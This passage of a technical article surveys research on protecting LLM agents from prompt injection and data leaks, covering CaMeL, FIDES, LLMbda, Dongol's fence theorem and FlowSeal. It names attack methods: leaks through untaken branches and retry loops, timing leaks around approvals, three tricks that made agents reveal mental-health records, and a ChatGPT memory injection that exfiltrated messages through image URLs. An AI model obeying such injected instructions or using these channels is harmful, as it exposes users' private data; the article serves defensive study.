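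FIDES lets the planner choose tool calls one at a time. The planner's context has a label that combines the labels of everything in it, and the software checks each call against that label and the labels of the call's inputs. FIDES can also keep results in variables that the planner doesn't read, so that one untrusted email doesn't restrict every later call.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines how far these guarantees reach. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop. By design, it does not track secrets through branches, so a "yes" that depends on Alice's balance could pass. FIDES also has an option to let through values from a small set, such as true or false, because they carry little information, but its designers left that option off in their own evaluation. CaMeL can run any program the planner writes,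 but it has no comparable theorem, and the paper identifies two gaps in its tracking.

### The branch the program did not take

Suppose an agent must not reveal whether an account balance is above a limit. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only when the balance is above the limit, because the email is sent inside a branch that depends on the secret. But a program can record the fact in a variable and send the email later. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program takes the branch that changes it.

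Garby and colleagues use an example from the 1970s. It can be explained with two variables, A and B, which both start as "yes" with a public label.

| Step | Balance above the limit | Balance not above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the limit, set A to "no" | A becomes "no" and secret | A stays "yes" and public |
| If A is "yes", set B to "no" | B stays "yes" and public | B becomes "no" and public |
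| If B is "yes", send an email | The email goes out | No email goes out |

When the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so B keeps its public label even though it is still "yes" only because of the secret balance. CaMeL treats B as public and allows the email, so the recipient learns from its arrival that the balance is high.

The standard remedy, which Austin and Flanagan introduced in 2009, is to stop the program before it changes a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the example, the program would stop at the first step if the balance were high.

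Dongol proves that a simpler system, which models CaMeL's normal mode, leaks in a related way. The system's tags follow data but ignore branches, so an agent can send a public "1" or "0" depending on the contents of a private note. Dongol does not model CaMeL's strict mode, which is meant to tag values with the conditions that controlled them. The gap in the table is harder to close because it remains even when labels follow the branches a program takes.

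### A retry loop outside the tracked code

A program can leak up to one bit by stopping, because an observer may learn whether it stopped. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of this size. In CaMeL, however, the interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and the labels don't cover that loop. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though it depends on the result of the previous one. If each attempt tests a different yes-or-no question about the secret, the total leak can grow by up to one bit per attempt.

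For example, a four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

The loop needs at most 14 answers to reveal the code, because 14 answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 codes, while 13 can distinguish only 8,192. An eight-digit code would need at most 27 answers.

CaMeL censors error messages to stop information passing between attempts, but has no formal guarantee that this works. Both gaps show that CaMeL accepts some programs it should block. To exploit them, an attacker would also have to get the planner to write such a program, and the planner does not read the attacker's text directly. The gaps are therefore stronger evidence that CaMeL's checks are not a guarantee than that attackers can easily steal data from it.

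### A proof that covers every program

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close these gaps. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. A program can copy a conversation, ask a question in the copy and then discard the copy, so programmers can build the dual-model pattern themselves. Retry loops are part of the program, so labels carry over from one attempt to the next.

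The central theorem is a form of noninterference that applies to every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Because a model's answers are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer might see. It also lets a secret affect whether the program finishes. If the program fails to finish with probability *p*₁ under one secret and *p*₂ under another, the probability of any visible result differs by at most

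(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2.

If the program fails 2% of the time under both secrets, for example, the difference is at most two percentage points.

The researchers checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorems apply to the interpreter that runs the agent, except for the code that makes the network call to the model. This avoids the common problem of engineers building something slightly different from the design that was proved secure.

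Accurate labels make an ordinary agent almost useless. If one conversation handles the whole task, everything the model writes after reading an email is untrusted. An email tool that requires a trusted subject and body would then reject every message.

The paper's test agent, Randori, avoids this by planning before it reads any real data. Its planner writes a program, corrects the mistakes using made-up data, and then writes the final version. That version may endorse, or treat as trusted, specific data such as the amount on a bill. A second theorem shows that endorsement weakens only the protection against untrusted data and can't expose secrets.

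### The banking tests and the cost of checking

The researchers tested Randori on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. They ran each of the 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and nine attacks three times with each of three models. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 attacked runs.

Both failures happened because the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to trust the file.

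The labels were only part of the reason the attacks failed in the other 1,294 runs. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. Even with its policy checks turned off, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attacks in the harder combinations with one model. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and attackers who adapt to a defence usually do much better. The benchmark included attempts to steal money as well as data, so the success rate doesn't measure data leaks alone.

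For two of the models, the researchers also ran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. The table gives the share of user tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori performed about as well as CaMeL did with its checks turned off. Turning the checks on roughly halved CaMeL's score. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between Randori and unchecked CaMeL.

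The comparison with checked CaMeL is also uneven, because Randori's tools had less strict policies and its planner could endorse data. Without endorsement, Randori's score fell from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75.0% to 62.5% with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

Girrens and Wang measured a similar trade-off in SPA, their agent, which also plans before it reads anything. Label checks reduced the success rate of one type of attack to zero on AgentDojo but lowered the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks involved using outside data in an important action, which is often what a user wants.

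SPA also protects data that an agent keeps between requests. For example, on Monday an agent might save an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number, and on Tuesday Alice might ask it to pay the invoice. SPA stores the invoice with its labels and shows the planner only a description of it. The labels still apply when Tuesday's plan uses the account number. In a version of AgentDojo with several linked requests, the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the checks again cut the share of tasks completed, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

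### Measuring only what the injection adds

Dongol's alternative, relative security, doesn't require a release policy for each task. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. If some attacker input *x* makes the real agent reveal the difference between two secrets,

*O*(*x*, *s*₁) ≠ *O*(*x*, *s*₂),

then some input *y*, possibly a different one, must make the reference agent reveal it too:

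*O*ᵣ(*y*, *s*₁) ≠ *O*ᵣ(*y*, *s*₂).

Suppose an attacker's email makes the meeting assistant send Alice's calendar. The attacker could have got the same calendar with a genuine meeting request, so the assistant is relatively secure against this injection. But if an injection makes it send a password reset code, the assistant fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

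An agent can meet this definition and still leak seriously. Suppose the agent's plan is to let a correspondent guess a secret number and reply only whether the guess was right, but an injection makes it send the whole number. The agent still passes because, for any two numbers, a correspondent could also tell them apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent. Yet the injection reveals far more than a single guess could. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret.

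### The fence theorem

In the example of Alice's email, a monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the message. Dongol calls this a fence and proves that every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof also establishes the stricter, uniform version.

The argument is a step-by-step comparison of the two agents. An injected instruction can influence the real agent only after the first untrusted read, and by then the monitor refuses every call the instruction could trigger. The attacker can't see a refused call, so the reference agent waits during that step. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code, and Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, verified them.

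The theorem applies under these conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
- The moments when the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies.
- The observer sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing, and the proof compares only runs with the same number of visible calls between reads.

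An agent that runs indefinitely also needs a model that eventually stops obeying injections. The agent may get its tools back only in a fresh session, after the software has cleared the untrusted text from the model's context.

Three examples show why the fence has to come first. In each, the agent can send messages, and the plan includes a lock that disables sending.

- **Late fence:** The agent reads the email, then a secret, and then applies the lock. An injected instruction can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
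- **Middle fence:** The agent reads the email, applies the lock and then reads the secret. The new secret is safe, but the instruction can send private data that was already in the agent's memory.
- **Early fence:** The agent applies the lock before it reads the email, so an injected instruction never has a chance to send anything.

A fence blocks legitimate calls too. In Dongol's model of the GitHub leak, a fence stops the agent from publishing private data in a proposed change, but it would also block one the user wanted. Relative security doesn't detect this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same fence. A monitor that refuses every call would satisfy relative security, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

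### Why approving the exact message can still leak

Approvals let an agent keep using a tool after it has read untrusted text. If Alice approves the next message whatever it contains, an injected instruction can make the agent send out her private data as that message. If she approves the exact text, only that text can go out. This protects her from an observer who sees only the contents and order of messages, but only if she reads what she approves, which people often don't.

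An observer who can also see timing may still learn something. Suppose the agent's memory records whether Alice has accepted a new job as "yes" or "no", and she approves the reply "yes" to an unrelated question. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send the private answer before the planned reply. If the private answer is "no", it doesn't match the approved text, so the monitor blocks it and the planned reply leaves at the usual time. If it is "yes", the monitor lets it through one step early and then blocks the planned reply, because the approval has already been used.

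In both cases the attacker receives a single "yes", but an early "yes" reveals that Alice has accepted the job. The proof treats each step as visible, so it doesn't show whether a real attacker could notice a one-step difference among ordinary network delays.

Dongol excludes other side channels, such as the encrypted traffic patterns that researchers have used to identify chat topics. The framework also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as an attacker's search engine. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. Many everyday agents work this way, including the basic loop that handled Alice's request.

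### Enforcement outside the model

An agent can also leak private data without any injected instruction, if someone it corresponds with asks for it in a misleading way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated agents that held other people's sensitive records, such as a mental health diagnosis. One defence gave the model detailed instructions to verify who was asking and get the data owner's consent.

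The researchers found three ways around it. In the first, the attacker asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so the model treated the request as teamwork and skipped the consent check. In the second, the attacker mixed true and false records and asked the agent to delete the errors, which revealed the true ones without the agent writing anything. In the third, the attacker sent an email that asked only for a short confirmation, while a shared page asked for the details.

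The researchers' own defence, FlowSeal, uses code outside the model to intercept every attempt to write or share something. If the data is going to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| Attack | Instructions to the model | FlowSeal |
|---|---:|---:|
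| Filling in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false records | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. Shim and colleagues also tried the record-deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where it leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items under another defence and none under FlowSeal.

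These results support placing the check where the model can't skip it. The code ensures that a check happens, but the decision still depends on a model's judgement. In the shared-document attack, leaks rose from 0.5% to 28.4% without the interceptor, and to 24.9% when the interceptor stayed in place but the separate model approved everything. When that model blocked everything, only 1.3% of items leaked, but the agent completed no harmless tasks.

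The paper's theorem has the same limit, because it proves only that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly approves it. FlowSeal was also overcautious in a test where the data owner would consent if asked. It shared only 32.7% of the permitted items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection or side channels, so their results don't show how well FlowSeal would protect Alice from the email.

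### What the surrounding software has to guarantee

The proofs by Dongol and by Garby and colleagues cover data that leaves through the messages and tool calls in their models. To apply these proofs to a real product, its developers have to make sure nothing else in the software lets data out. Dongol lists seven assumptions about that software, and researchers have found products in which some of these assumptions would fail.

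| Assumption | A case where it would fail |
|---|---|
| The monitor controls every tool call and every untrusted read | Atlassian's Rovo could still open web addresses after administrators had turned off web search |
| A refused request has no effect the attacker can see | Amazon's sandbox blocked a connection after the name lookup had already gone out |
| Showing an answer to the user sends nothing to the attacker | Superhuman loaded an image that submitted the user's emails to a form |
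| A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text | ChatGPT kept an injected instruction in its long-term memory |
| The attacker can't write to sources the agent trusts | Copilot Cowork followed instructions hidden in a skill file |

The ChatGPT case comes from a 2024 report by Johann Rehberger. A malicious page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory, which the software loaded into every later conversation. In each new answer, ChatGPT included an image whose address contained the user's messages. Dongol shows that a fence fails here if it treats saved memories as trusted. If the fence instead treats loading the memory as an untrusted read, it withdraws the image tool in time and the theorem applies.

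Garby and colleagues make similar assumptions. Developers have to label each data source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. If someone labels a customer database as public, the theorem still holds, but it no longer protects the customers' data. The language also assumes that all of an agent's data sources are part of the program, but a real agent works with outside services that change while it runs.

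The theorem allows each run to reveal whether it finished. If a scheduler or user keeps restarting an agent that the software has stopped, and an attacker can see which attempts succeed, the restarts can reveal a secret one bit at a time, as CaMeL's retry loop could.
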